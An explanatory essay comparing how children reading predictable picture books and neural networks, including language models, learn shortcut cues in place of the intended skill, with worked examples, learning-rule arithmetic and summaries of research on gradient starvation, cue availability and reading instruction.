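# Training material that can be passed without learning the skill: beginners' reading books and language-model curricula

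## What does it mean to pass without learning the skill?

A learner can do well on training material without acquiring the skill it was meant to teach. Teachers and psychologists have argued for decades about this problem in beginners' reading books. Machine-learning researchers meet it when they train neural networks, programs that adjust very large sets of internal numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. In both cases, some feature of the material accompanies the right answer, and the learner comes to use that feature instead of the skill.

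The first page of a beginners' book might show a dog above the words "I see a dog", the next a cat above "I see a cat", and so on through the animals. A child who has heard the first page can recite the rest correctly by repeating "I see a" and naming the animal in the picture, without looking at the letters. Many classrooms use such books, known as predictable texts. *At a Loss for Words* (Hanford, 2019) describes a kindergarten lesson in California with a book in which every sentence begins "Look at the". The teacher guessed "butterfly" from the picture while the word was still covered, then uncovered it and pointed to its first letter. A boy at another school said he could read his book with his eyes shut.

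The *target skill* is what the training should teach, in this case reading a word from its letters. A *cue* is any feature of the material that helps to predict the right answer, such as the picture. A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on a cue and works on the training material but is not the target skill, such as saying "I see a" and then naming the animal. A cue's *availability* is how easily a learner picks it up, regardless of how well it predicts the answer. A drawing of a dog is much more available to a five-year-old than the three letters underneath it.

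### An example with numbers

*Cue reliability* is the share of training items on which the cue points to the right answer. It is 100% in the animal book but lower in most material. Suppose developers train a model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, using 1,000 examples, half of each kind. In 950 of them, favourable reviews end in an exclamation mark and unfavourable ones in a full stop. In the other 50, the punctuation is reversed. Cue reliability is then 95%, and a rule based only on the final character labels 950 reviews correctly.

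The same rule can be tested on new reviews in two ways. A *matched test* keeps the regularities of the training material, so punctuation again agrees with the label on 95% of items and the rule scores 95%. A *conflict test* contains only items on which the cue and the target skill lead to different answers, which here means positive reviews that end in a full stop and negative reviews that end in an exclamation mark. The rule scores 0% on this test. A person who can tell praise from complaint would do equally well on both tests.

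More generally, if the cue agrees with the label on a share *q* of a test's items, the cue-only rule scores *q*. At *q* = 0.5, punctuation carries no information about the label, so the rule does no better than chance. *Decorrelation* means changing training material until the cue no longer predicts the answer.

A learner may also have part of the skill. Suppose it judges a share *m* of the reviews by their content, always correctly, and the rest by punctuation. Its matched score is *m* + 0.95(1 − *m*), or 0.95 + 0.05*m*, and its conflict score is *m*. With half the skill, it scores 97.5% on the matched test and 50% on the conflict test. Going from no skill to full skill raises the matched score by only five points, so a high matched score is weak evidence that the learner has the skill.

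Conflict items sometimes occur by accident. Hanford describes a first-grader named Rodney who came to a page with a picture of a girl licking an ice cream and a dog licking a bone. The text was "My little dog likes to eat with me." Rodney said, "My dog likes to lick his bone", and carried on, unaware that he had not read the sentence.

Machine-learning researchers often call the link between a cue and a label a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an association between a label and an attribute that does not determine the label, since the attribute also occurs in other classes. The survey lists other names for the problem, including dataset bias and simplicity bias. It also distinguishes average error from error on the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and attribute. The film reviews form four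 groups. The cue-only rule is 95% accurate on average but gets every review wrong in the two small groups, where punctuation and content disagree.

### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

The best-known early case is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and seemed able to read. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. With numerals on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time in the first condition and 8% in the second. On addition problems, he got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the total and 3 of 31 when they did not. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners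 made without meaning to as the taps reached the right number. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many separate failures of neural networks were one problem of this kind. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the training images by either shape or position. It sorted new images with the same layout easily, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape.

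### How developers train a language model

Geirhos and colleagues drew most of their examples from image recognition. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its probabilities at each point with the word that came next, and adjust its internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

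*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same procedure to a smaller collection of prompts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses answers that the model generates itself. A program called a *verifier* checks each answer, for instance by comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result or by running code against a set of tests. Answers that pass receive a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

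"Passing" means something different at each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model passes by assigning high probability to the example answer, and it can use any feature of the prompt that helps predict that answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it passes when the verifier accepts its output. A verifier that checks only the final result rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

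### What a shortcut is not

An observer can mistake memorising single items for learning a shortcut. In *Predictable Books*, Goldberg describes a lesson for struggling first-graders with a book called *Friends*, about a big dog and a little dog. The teacher reads the whole text aloud before the children get their copies, and they then "recite sentences from memory". A child who does only this will be stuck at the next book. A child who has noticed the pattern (Orson has a big something, Taco has a little one) and looks at the pictures can manage new books of the same type. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. A network that has overfitted, or fitted peculiarities of its training items, fails even on a matched test. One that has learned a shortcut passes that test but fails when the regularity it relies on changes. They describe shortcut learning as "a failure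 to generalise in the intended direction", since the network has learned something and does apply it to new cases.

For language models, the corresponding worry is contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training text. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this from shortcut learning. As evidence of contamination, it cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that models did better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent questions that had stayed private. New questions of the same kind are enough to expose contamination, but they don't expose shortcuts.

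A learner can also fail a conflict test through plain ignorance, and only the kind of error distinguishes this from relying on a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models on two tasks, each always shown from its own camera viewpoint. They then gave the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other, and measured a "shortcut rate", the percentage of these episodes in which the robot went for the task previously paired with the viewpoint. Other failures do not count towards this rate, so a rate of zero does not prove skill. Two versions of one small model took no shortcuts, but only the version with earlier training in movement had some success at every level of difference between the viewpoints.

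With two classes there is no third answer to give, and the sign of a shortcut is a conflict score well below chance. These are the expected scores for the film reviews:

| Learner | Training items | Matched test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by content | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses punctuation only | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Has memorised the training reviews, otherwise guesses | 100% | 50% | 50% |
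| Guesses throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### A hard case: the skilled reader and the ambiguous word

People who have a skill use cues too, so a definition of passing without the skill would be useless if it covered everyone who uses them. For example, a fluent reader might come across the sentence "The fisherman sat down on the bank." *The Processing of Lexical Ambiguity*, a study of Greek-speaking children and adults, points out that "bank" has the same spelling and sound whether it means the side of a river or a financial establishment. The reader uses the word "fisherman" to work out which meaning is intended. This seems similar to the child who uses the picture to work out that a word is "cat", because both rely on something other than the letters of the word itself.

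The fluent reader uses context only for what the letters leave open. She has already identified the word "bank" from its letters, and needs context to tell which meaning is intended. If the page said "boat" instead, she would say "boat", even if the rest of the sentence suggested a riverside. Rodney, in the same position, said what the picture suggested. Words such as "tear" are harder because context decides even the pronunciation, as in a tear in the eye and a tear in a coat. But the letters have already narrowed the options to two, and a skilled reader will not say "tear" when the page has "drop", even beside a picture of a weeping child. A ban on all use of context would get these cases wrong, so the test is whether the reader follows the letters or the context when the two disagree.

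Research on reading supports this distinction. Rayner, Foorman and colleagues (2001), in *How Psychological Science Informs the Teaching of Reading*, concluded that context matters a good deal for interpreting meaning, but that skilled readers identify words quickly and with little help from it. Less skilled readers rely on context to work out what a word is. How context helps with meaning is less settled. One hypothesis, which *Processing Homophones Interactively* sets out for spoken words, is that every meaning of an ambiguous word becomes active at once and context only selects among them afterwards. Decades of experiments have not settled the question. The distinction does not depend on the answer, because the dispute is about the meanings of a word that the listener has actually heard.

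Whether someone has passed without learning the skill depends on which skill the lesson is meant to teach. Looking at the picture may be part of what the teacher wants in a lesson on following a story, but it is a shortcut in a lesson on reading words from their letters. Geirhos and colleagues concede that, for machines too, which solution is the intended one "is clearly in the eye of the beholder".

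The same question about legitimate use arises with language models. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) used SFT to teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions about short videos, after removing every question that the original model could answer reliably from the text alone. Even so, the model's accuracy without the video rose from 19.3% to 49.8% on new questions of the same kind. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be a defect, because a model can reasonably form an expectation from the wording and combine it with what the video shows. With the video, the model's accuracy rose even more, from 49.1% to 89.6%.

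The problem appeared on a different set of videos with differently written questions. Accuracy with the video was 61.1%, the same as before training, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. Having the video had raised the model's accuracy by about 40 points before training, but raised it by only about 23 afterward. A model that can answer without the video may still use it when it is available, but the narrower gap is fairly strong evidence that this model had come to rely less on the video and more on the wording of the questions.

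The skill would have earned a higher score than the shortcut in the film-review example and the same score in the animal book. The first question is therefore how learners come to rely on such regularities instead of the skill. The second, more practical question is how a teacher or developer should build a *curriculum* (the choice, proportions and order of the training material) to prevent this.

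## Why does a learner settle on the easier cue?

Most explanations of why a learner relies on one cue more than another begin with its errors. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns from an event only to the extent that the event surprises it. Engineers use the same rule, which they call the delta rule, to train linear networks. These are the simplest neural networks, and their output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each cue has a weight, the strength with which it supports an answer. After each item, the learner adds up the weights of the cues that were present, compares the sum with a target, and changes each of those weights as follows:

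change in weight = learning rate × (target − sum of the weights present)

The part in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for every cue on the page. The learning rate is higher for more available cues.

### Two cues that are always right

Suppose a page shows a picture of a dog above the word "dog", and a child has to say the word. The target is 1, which means saying "dog" with full confidence. The learning rate is 0.4 for the picture and 0.1 for the letters. Both cues are 100% reliable, and both weights start at 0.

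| Step | Error before the step | Picture's weight after | Letters' weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Many | close to 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two rates add up to 0.5, so every step halves the error. Four-fifths of each correction goes to the picture and one-fifth to the letters, so when no error is left and learning stops, the picture has a weight of 0.8 and the letters 0.2. If the teacher covers the picture, the letters alone give 0.2. If she creates a conflict item by putting a picture of a cat above the word "dog", the picture supports "cat" at 0.8 and the letters support "dog" at 0.2.

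The letters alone were enough to learn from, since on pages with no pictures their weight would have passed 0.9 after 22 steps and kept rising towards 1. When the picture is there, most of the error disappears before the letters gain much weight. Psychologists call this cue competition, and it is more severe when the learner already knows one of the cues. If the picture's weight is 1 before the child sees any print, there is no error on an illustrated page, and the letters' weight stays at 0 however many such pages follow.

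These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the child takes in both cues on every page. A child who never looks at the print has a learning rate of zero for the letters.

### Pages without the picture

Now suppose that, after the weights have settled at 0.8 for the picture and 0.2 for the letters, the teacher alternates plain pages, which have only the word, with illustrated ones. On the first plain page the letters give 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the letters' weight rises to 0.28. On the next illustrated page the two weights add up to 1.08, which overshoots the target of 1. The rule therefore lowers both weights, the letters' to 0.272 and the picture's to 0.768, even though the picture has always indicated the right word.

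After ten such pairs of pages the weights are 0.39 for the picture and 0.66 for the letters, and after fifty they are 0.01 and 0.99. They can settle only at 0 and 1, because a plain page leaves no error only if the letters' weight is 1, and an illustrated page then leaves no error only if the picture's weight is 0. The learning rates affect how long this takes but not the final weights.

Each plain page eventually reduces the picture's weight by about 8%, almost regardless of how many illustrated pages come in between. If only one page in twenty is plain, the child needs roughly the same number of plain pages but must read far more pages in total. A child whose lessons stop early may never read enough plain pages.

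### Gradient starvation

Deep networks, which have several layers of weights, learn by a more general form of the same procedure. For each training item, the algorithm computes a *gradient*, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Classifiers usually learn with an error measure called cross-entropy, under which each item's gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. This factor is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so the second item has a fiftieth of the influence, whichever cue produced the high probability.

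Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, used the term *gradient starvation* for what happens once one feature is enough to get most items right: those items then supply almost no gradient for learning other features. In their model, every item of one class contains feature A, and a share *f* of them also contains feature B. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so B is a perfect sign of the class whenever it appears. Suppose training stops once the network gives every item of the class a probability of at least 99.99%, or odds of 9,999 to 1. The paper proves that the odds for an item with only feature B are then at most 9,999 to the power *f*. If *f* is 0.1, this limit is about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 72%.

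They also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. The network classified new pictures perfectly when they were altered in the same way, but got only 43.2% right on unaltered ones, where guessing would give about 50%. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines. The score shows that these features did not determine the network's answers, though the network could still have represented them internally.

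Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. Each feature has a strength, and the trained network's response to a feature is how much that feature contributes to its outputs. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens whenever two features overlap in the training items and one is stronger than the other. The proof covers two-class problems under cross-entropy and treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, which is accurate for extremely wide networks.

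Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the effect with two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then moved the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap between the classes. The network now separated them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

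Starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant feature is just as reliable on new items, a network that has learned little else has also failed to learn many accidental details of its training set. Both papers suggest that this may help explain why networks with far more weights than training items still do well on matched tests.

### When availability outweighs reliability

A feature's strength, as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, combines its reliability with its availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately, calling them *predictivity* and *availability*. Each item in their artificial datasets was a list of 100 numbers that encoded two cues. They made a cue more available by multiplying its part of the list by a larger factor.

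To measure reliance on the more available cue, they tested each trained network on 900 combinations of cue values and recorded how far its answers followed one cue or the other. They subtracted the result for a statistically optimal classifier, because even that classifier uses the less reliable cue to some extent. The difference, called *shortcut bias*, lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the network relies on the cues as the optimal classifier does.

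When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If that cue was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable. In one set of experiments, the more available cue was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, but the more available cue was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks with more layers were more biased toward that cue on these data.

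The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a square and a larger circle, and the colour of each predicted the label. An 18-layer image network relied on the circle's colour even when the square's was more reliable. They also used photographs of birds against land or water, in which the bird was a 99% reliable cue to the label. As they made the background more reliable, accuracy on photographs in which bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those photographs rose again when they reduced the background's area or removed its colour. This is good evidence that availability matters in its own right, because they changed the background's prominence while keeping its reliability the same.

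Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero whenever their input is negative) is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂

where *a* is a cue's availability and *μ* is a number that rises with its reliability. For a cue that is right 90% of the time *μ* is about 1.28, and for one that is right 60% of the time it is about 0.25. The poorer cue therefore wins if it is a little more than five times as available. The derivation assumes a very wide network and items that vary little within each class, and it replaces the network's true mathematical form with a simpler approximation. It predicts which cue has more influence but says little about how much more.

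### Are linear networks biased too?

Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, and they proved that linear networks don't have it. Their proof for the nonlinear case covers only the simple ReLU network just described, so it doesn't show that the bias is inevitable in all nonlinear architectures. The claim about linear networks also seems to conflict with the dog page, where a linear learner ended up with four times as much weight on the picture as on the letters. The picture's advantage fits their definition of availability. If the picture's input is twice as large as the letters', the delta rule changes its contribution four times as fast, which gives rates of 0.4 and 0.1.

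The two results are compatible because the data differ. On the illustrated dog pages, the picture and the letters always indicate the same word, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including 0.5 and 0.5 or 0 and 1. No single weighting is best, so the learning rates determine which one the learner reaches. In the datasets of Hermann and colleagues, both cues are sometimes wrong, and not always on the same items. One weighting is therefore best, and a linear network ends up close to it regardless of how available each cue is.

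Plain pages have the same effect on the dog example, since only the weights 0 and 1 fit both kinds of page. In a linear learner, then, availability affects the speed of learning and determines which solution the learner reaches when several fit the data. In a nonlinear network, availability can also outweigh the evidence in the data.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a further way in which a linear network can favour a shortcut. They start from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that measures how much a training step on one item changes the network's output on another. The kernel has *eigenfunctions*, patterns across the items that the network learns independently of one another, and each has an *eigenvalue* that sets how fast the network learns it. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 4 and another has 1, the error on the first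 falls to a sixteenth in the time the error on the second takes to halve.

In their model, most training items belong to large clusters that share the shortcut, and the conflict items form small clusters. The patterns that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished, provided that items vary within each cluster. When the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at a distance of 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, apart from its sign,

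*π* / (*V* + *π*)

where *π* is the cluster's share of the training items and *V* is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the items gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. With no variance, both get 1. Lim and colleagues argue that the assumption of small variation, which Hermann and colleagues needed for their proof, is risky because items in real datasets are widely scattered.

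This is compatible with the earlier result. The formula describes the linear network that best fits the training set, and that network gives more weight to the majority. Hermann and colleagues measured departures from the best classifier, so a linear network could have no bias by their measure and still do badly on conflict items. Lim and colleagues obtained their formula for squared error, so cross-entropy is not the only source of the problem.

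They then looked at a larger image network trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces. The labels the network had learned matched the fast patterns better than the correct labels did. But the researchers had identified those learned labels from the network's predictions, so this shows only that what the network learned was easy to learn. For a more direct test, they used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. Their measure of the shortcut's availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square.

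### A shortcut that provably wins

Approximating a network by its kernel ignores how a real network changes its internal features as it learns. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network without that simplification. They followed both of its layers through training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a batch of randomly drawn items. Every batch is new, so the network cannot succeed by memorising.

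Each item is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The target skill is exclusive-or (XOR), which means labeling an item +1 if its first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Either of these numbers alone agrees with the label exactly half the time. The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label on a share 1 − *λ* of the items. The other numbers are random. A smaller *λ* makes the shortcut stronger, and at *λ* = 0.05 it is right 95% of the time, the same as punctuation in the film reviews. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the items where the shortcut is right the majority group and the others the minority group. Accuracy on the minority group is therefore a conflict score.

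The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron has a weight on every input and an output weight, which determines whether its activity counts towards +1 or −1. Training goes through three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each neuron, the weight on the third number comes to have the same sign as the output weight. From then on, growth in either one speeds up growth in the other.
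- **Phase Ib** is longer but still brief. The weight on the third number grows exponentially. The weights that compute XOR also grow, at a similar percentage rate, but the part of their growth that does not depend on their current size is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. With 100 inputs, that is a factor of ten. Nothing is holding the skill back yet, but the shortcut has a large head start. By the end, the network's answer on almost every item is simply the third number.
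- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The network is now confident and correct on the majority items, so they supply little gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, but it keeps growing, and the gradient for the XOR weights becomes exponentially small.

Phase II closely resembles gradient starvation, but here the network learns its own features. The main theorem shows that, as *d* grows, accuracy at the end of a stated training period tends to 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group. The same kind of network needs about that long to learn XOR when the third number is uninformative, so without the shortcut it could have learned the skill in that time and from that amount of data.

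The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a wide enough hidden layer, and batches of many more than *d* items. The most restrictive condition is that *λ* must shrink faster than 1/log *d*, so conflict items become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer. The theorem does not cover a fixed share of conflict items, such as 5%, or training that continues indefinitely. Only the analysis of phase II depends on the condition on *λ*, and the shortcut's early lead also appears when *λ* is constant.

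### When conflict items are less rare

LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence about what happens after that early lead when *λ* stays constant. The shortcut stops growing once the network's confidence on majority items reaches 1 − *λ*, the reliability of the third number. If confidence rises further, the errors on conflict items outweigh the gains on the rest, and the weight on the third number begins to fall. The XOR weights are then suppressed less and can start to grow.

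In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, this happened when *λ* was large enough. Several neurons began responding to the XOR signal at around step 500. The neurons then split into two groups, one responding mainly to the XOR signal and the other mainly to the third number. The first group was larger when conflict items were more common. In related runs with 50 neurons, the networks eventually classified both groups of items perfectly, but the shortcut showed no sign of disappearing, even when it was weak. A perfect score on a conflict test therefore does not show that a network has lost the shortcut.

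For an idealised version with a single neuron, they derived the time at which the skill overtakes the shortcut:

*τ* = log(√*γ* / *s*) / (2*λ*(1 − *λ*)*γ*), where *γ* = log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*)

Here *s* is the initial strength of the XOR signal. If *s* is 0.01, reducing the share of conflict items from 10% to 1% makes the wait nearly five times as long, and reducing it to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long. These figures leave out interactions between neurons, and LaBonte and Muthukumar have no proof for the full network. But with the dog pages, too, rarer plain pages meant a longer wait.

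### How reliance on a shortcut changes during training

A network's use of a shortcut can therefore depend on when someone tests it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed a similar sequence with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the version the researchers analysed most closely, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green. The network learned colour quickly at the start, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. When the researchers added random noise to the pictures, colour kept its influence for longer.

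Colour took an early lead partly because it accounted for 25% of the variation among the pictures, while the distinction between low and high digits accounted for 17%. To explain what happens afterwards, Li and colleagues modelled training as a game in which each item is a player with two strategies. It can push the weights towards a part of the network that handles the skill or towards a part that handles the shortcut. An item's payoff is the fall in its own error, and strategies with higher payoffs spread.

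Error can be lowest on every item when all the items push the model towards the skill. But if most push it towards the shortcut, error rises on any item that pushes the other way, so the shortcut can persist even though it leaves every item worse off. When each update averages over the whole training set, the model settles on the shortcut. When updates use small random batches, some batches contain many items that push towards the skill. Those items reduce one another's error, and the model settles on the skill.

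LaBonte and Muthukumar reach a seemingly contradictory result under different conditions. Their network also learns from random batches but ends up with the shortcut. Their theorem requires almost no conflict items and very large batches, which average out much of the randomness. It also describes the network after a fixed time, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns the long run. The game also rests on stronger assumptions, including that the network already has separate parts for the skill and the shortcut. Li and colleagues found some support for this assumption in a trained network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, where three neurons were enough to identify the digit class and a different neuron identified the colour.

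Li and colleagues' direct comparison of batch sizes is less convincing. A network trained on the whole set at once scored 97.1% on new pictures, and one trained in batches of 128 scored 98.1%. These are matched scores, which change little as a learner acquires the skill. If colour was 90% reliable in this test and both networks worked like the part-skilled learner in the film-review example, they used the digit's shape on about 71% and 81% of the pictures respectively. Li and colleagues also compared how individual pictures influenced the weights by the end of training. These influences still grouped the pictures by colour after whole-set training, but by digit class after small-batch training.

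Language models show signs of a similar sequence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) followed the language model OLMo2 through saved versions from its pretraining. Accuracy on prompts containing a negation fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. The paper suggests that components favouring the answer to the prompt without the negation may have formed early. This would account for the initial fall, since guessing alone would not make accuracy drop. The accuracy curve does not identify those components or show when they formed. OLMo2's outputs were sensitive to negation from an early stage, even while its accuracy was falling, so the fall was not simply due to insensitivity to the word "not".

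## What do different kinds of beginners' books let a child do?

A beginners' book has to work for a child who can read almost nothing. Menon and Hiebert (2003) identify three prominent views on which features make a book easier for the child to read: repetition of common words, predictable sentences with engaging content, and words the child can *decode*, or turn into sounds letter by letter. The "Dick and Jane" readers, which date from the 1930s, relied on repetition. They suited the whole-word method, which Rayner and colleagues describe as starting with 50 to 100 words taught by sight, then teaching later words as wholes too.

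Today's debate is mostly between people who favor predictable sentences and people who favor decodable words. Their books differ in how much help a page gives besides the letters. On the illustrated dog pages, a learner who could answer from the picture learned little about the print.

### Decodable text

A *decodable text* consists mostly of words whose letter-sound patterns the child has already learned in lessons. Here is an invented page for a girl who has learned the usual sounds of *s*, *a*, *t*, *p*, *i*, *n*, *m* and *d*, and who knows "a" and "the" by sight:

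> Pam sat in the sand. Tim dips a tin in it.

She can work out nine of the eleven words from their letters and already knows the other two. The illustration might show two children at the seaside, but she could guess "beach" and "bucket" from it as easily as "sand" and "tin". She could recite the page if someone had read it to her first, and she might guess "sand" from the picture and the letter *s*. Otherwise, she can hardly get through the page without reading the letters.

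The same page is much less decodable for a classmate who has not yet learned *m* and *d*. He can sound out only five of the eleven words, or 45% instead of 82%. In *Should We Teach with Decodable Text?*, Shanahan (2018) complains that researchers have never agreed on what the term means. At first, decodability meant the proportion of words in which every letter has its main sound, so "pet" and "nap" counted but "cow" and "come" did not. Some researchers later set a required percentage, and others counted only the patterns that the children had learned, which makes nearly every book decodable eventually.

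Limiting the spelling patterns also affects the vocabulary. Hiebert (2009), in *The (Mis)Match between Texts and Students*, analysed an American reading programme published in 2007. Rare words made up 19% of the text in its decodable kindergarten books, compared with 7% in its first-grade anthology, although most of the rare kindergarten words had simple vowel spellings. One kindergarten book contains the sentence "Nan can rap the tan pot", which a child is unlikely to guess or to have heard before.

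### Predictable text

The animal book that runs "I see a dog", "I see a cat" and so on is a predictable text. If it has ten pages and a child has heard the first page, the child can work out the remaining 36 words from the sentence pattern and the pictures, as long as each picture suggests only one name.

When a picture suggests two names, such as "dog" and "puppy", a child can choose between them by the first letter alone. Hanford describes a kindergarten class in Michigan that had reached the word "bear" on a page with a picture of a fox and a bear. The teacher pointed out that the word began with *b* and asked which animal it was. Molly Woodworth, a parent helping in the class, was alarmed because she had used the same trick as a child to hide how badly she read.

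Many of the words in these books are too hard for beginners to decode. *The problem with predictable text*, an article by Five from Five, an Australian group that supports phonics (the teaching of letter-sound relationships), gives "porcupine" and "forest" as examples. Few children could sound these out in their first months at school, even with good phonics lessons, so most have to rely on the picture or on having memorised the word.

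### Levelled text

A *levelled text* is a book that has a place on a graded scale of overall difficulty. On the scale that Reading Recovery, a tutoring programme for struggling first-graders, made popular, a judge considers the print and layout, the content, the structure and the language, and then gives the book a single level. Books at the lowest levels are often predictable texts. One from further up the scale might read like this:

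> It rained all night. In the morning, Ben's boots were full of water. "Oh no!" said Ben. "I left them by the gate."

This text has no sentence pattern for a child to repeat, and a picture of wet boots would help her with only a few of the words. She has to recognise most of the others by sight or sound them out. She can still say "door" instead of "gate" and the story will make sense, and whether that counts as a mistake depends on the listener.

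A book's level gives a teacher little information about its words. Hiebert reports that Cunningham and colleagues found that levelled books gave almost no support for teaching children to decode, and that the words did not become steadily harder from one level to the next. In *The Role of Text Vocabulary*, Bruner describes an experiment in which 78 first-graders each read six 100-word stories, all at the same level. Differences in how common the stories' words were accounted for 12% of the variation between texts in accuracy and 21% in reading speed.

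The categories also overlap. The decodable kindergarten book with Nan and her pot has the consecutive sentences "We like to rap on the pot. We like to rap on the lid." A child who has learned the first sentence and can see a picture of a lid can say the second without decoding it. So a book whose words have taught spellings still lets a child skip decoding if it repeats the sentence frame and illustrates the word that changes.

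### Reading as a guessing game

The theory behind predictable books comes largely from Kenneth Goodman, an American education professor who in 1967 described reading as "a psycholinguistic guessing game". He argued that readers predict words from three kinds of cue: letters, grammar and meaning. *Three-Cueing and the Law* (Shanahan, 2024) illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The sailor lifted the". The next word is probably a noun and must be something a sailor could lift. If it begins with *an*, "anchor" is a good guess, and the reader can skip the other four letters. Goodman thought that skill consisted of "more accurate first guesses" and that readers needed fewer letters as they improved.

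The New Zealand psychologist Marie Clay independently developed a similar theory and built Reading Recovery on it. Teaching children to identify words from meaning, grammar and letters together became known as *three-cueing*. Its effect on teaching is clearest when a child makes a mistake. If a boy reads "house" as "horse", a teacher who follows Clay concludes that he relied too much on the look of the word, and asks him what would make sense. A phonics teacher concludes that he didn't look closely enough.

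If Goodman was right, a predictable book is a sensible place to start, because it lets a beginner practise prediction from the first day. His view of meaning also made exact words less important, so reading "door" for "gate" would hardly be a failure. In a later passage, included in New Learning Online's *Goodman on the Construction of Meaning in Reading*, he argued that readers make sense of a text they construct in their own heads, parallel to the published one.

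Goodman's evidence came from the errors people make when reading aloud, which he called miscues. These often fit the meaning or grammar of the sentence. Shanahan accepts that finding but points out that it describes only what people do when they misread. Suppose a girl reads 95 of 100 words correctly from their letters, guesses the other five from context, and gets three of those wrong. All three errors will fit the context, even though she used context for only five of the 100 words. *Rhetoric and Revolution*, which criticizes the 1967 paper, adds that Goodman took his examples from a selection of one child's misreadings.

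### Training wheels

Modern defenders of predictable books do not have to accept Goodman's account of skilled reading. Schwartz, a former president of the Reading Recovery Council of North America, agrees that skilled readers don't use meaning or grammar to recognise words, but says they don't sound words out letter by letter either. Phonics lessons and predictable books both have beginners do something they will later give up, so how experts read cannot settle which is the better way to begin.

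Schwartz calls predictable books "the equivalent of training wheels", which let a child practise pedalling and braking before she can balance. In his example, one page shows a man handing a child a red balloon, with the words "I like red balloons" below, and the balloon's colour changes on each page. A child who can't yet read can use this book to learn where the print starts, which way it runs, and how each spoken word matches a printed one. She may also notice how some letters relate to sounds.

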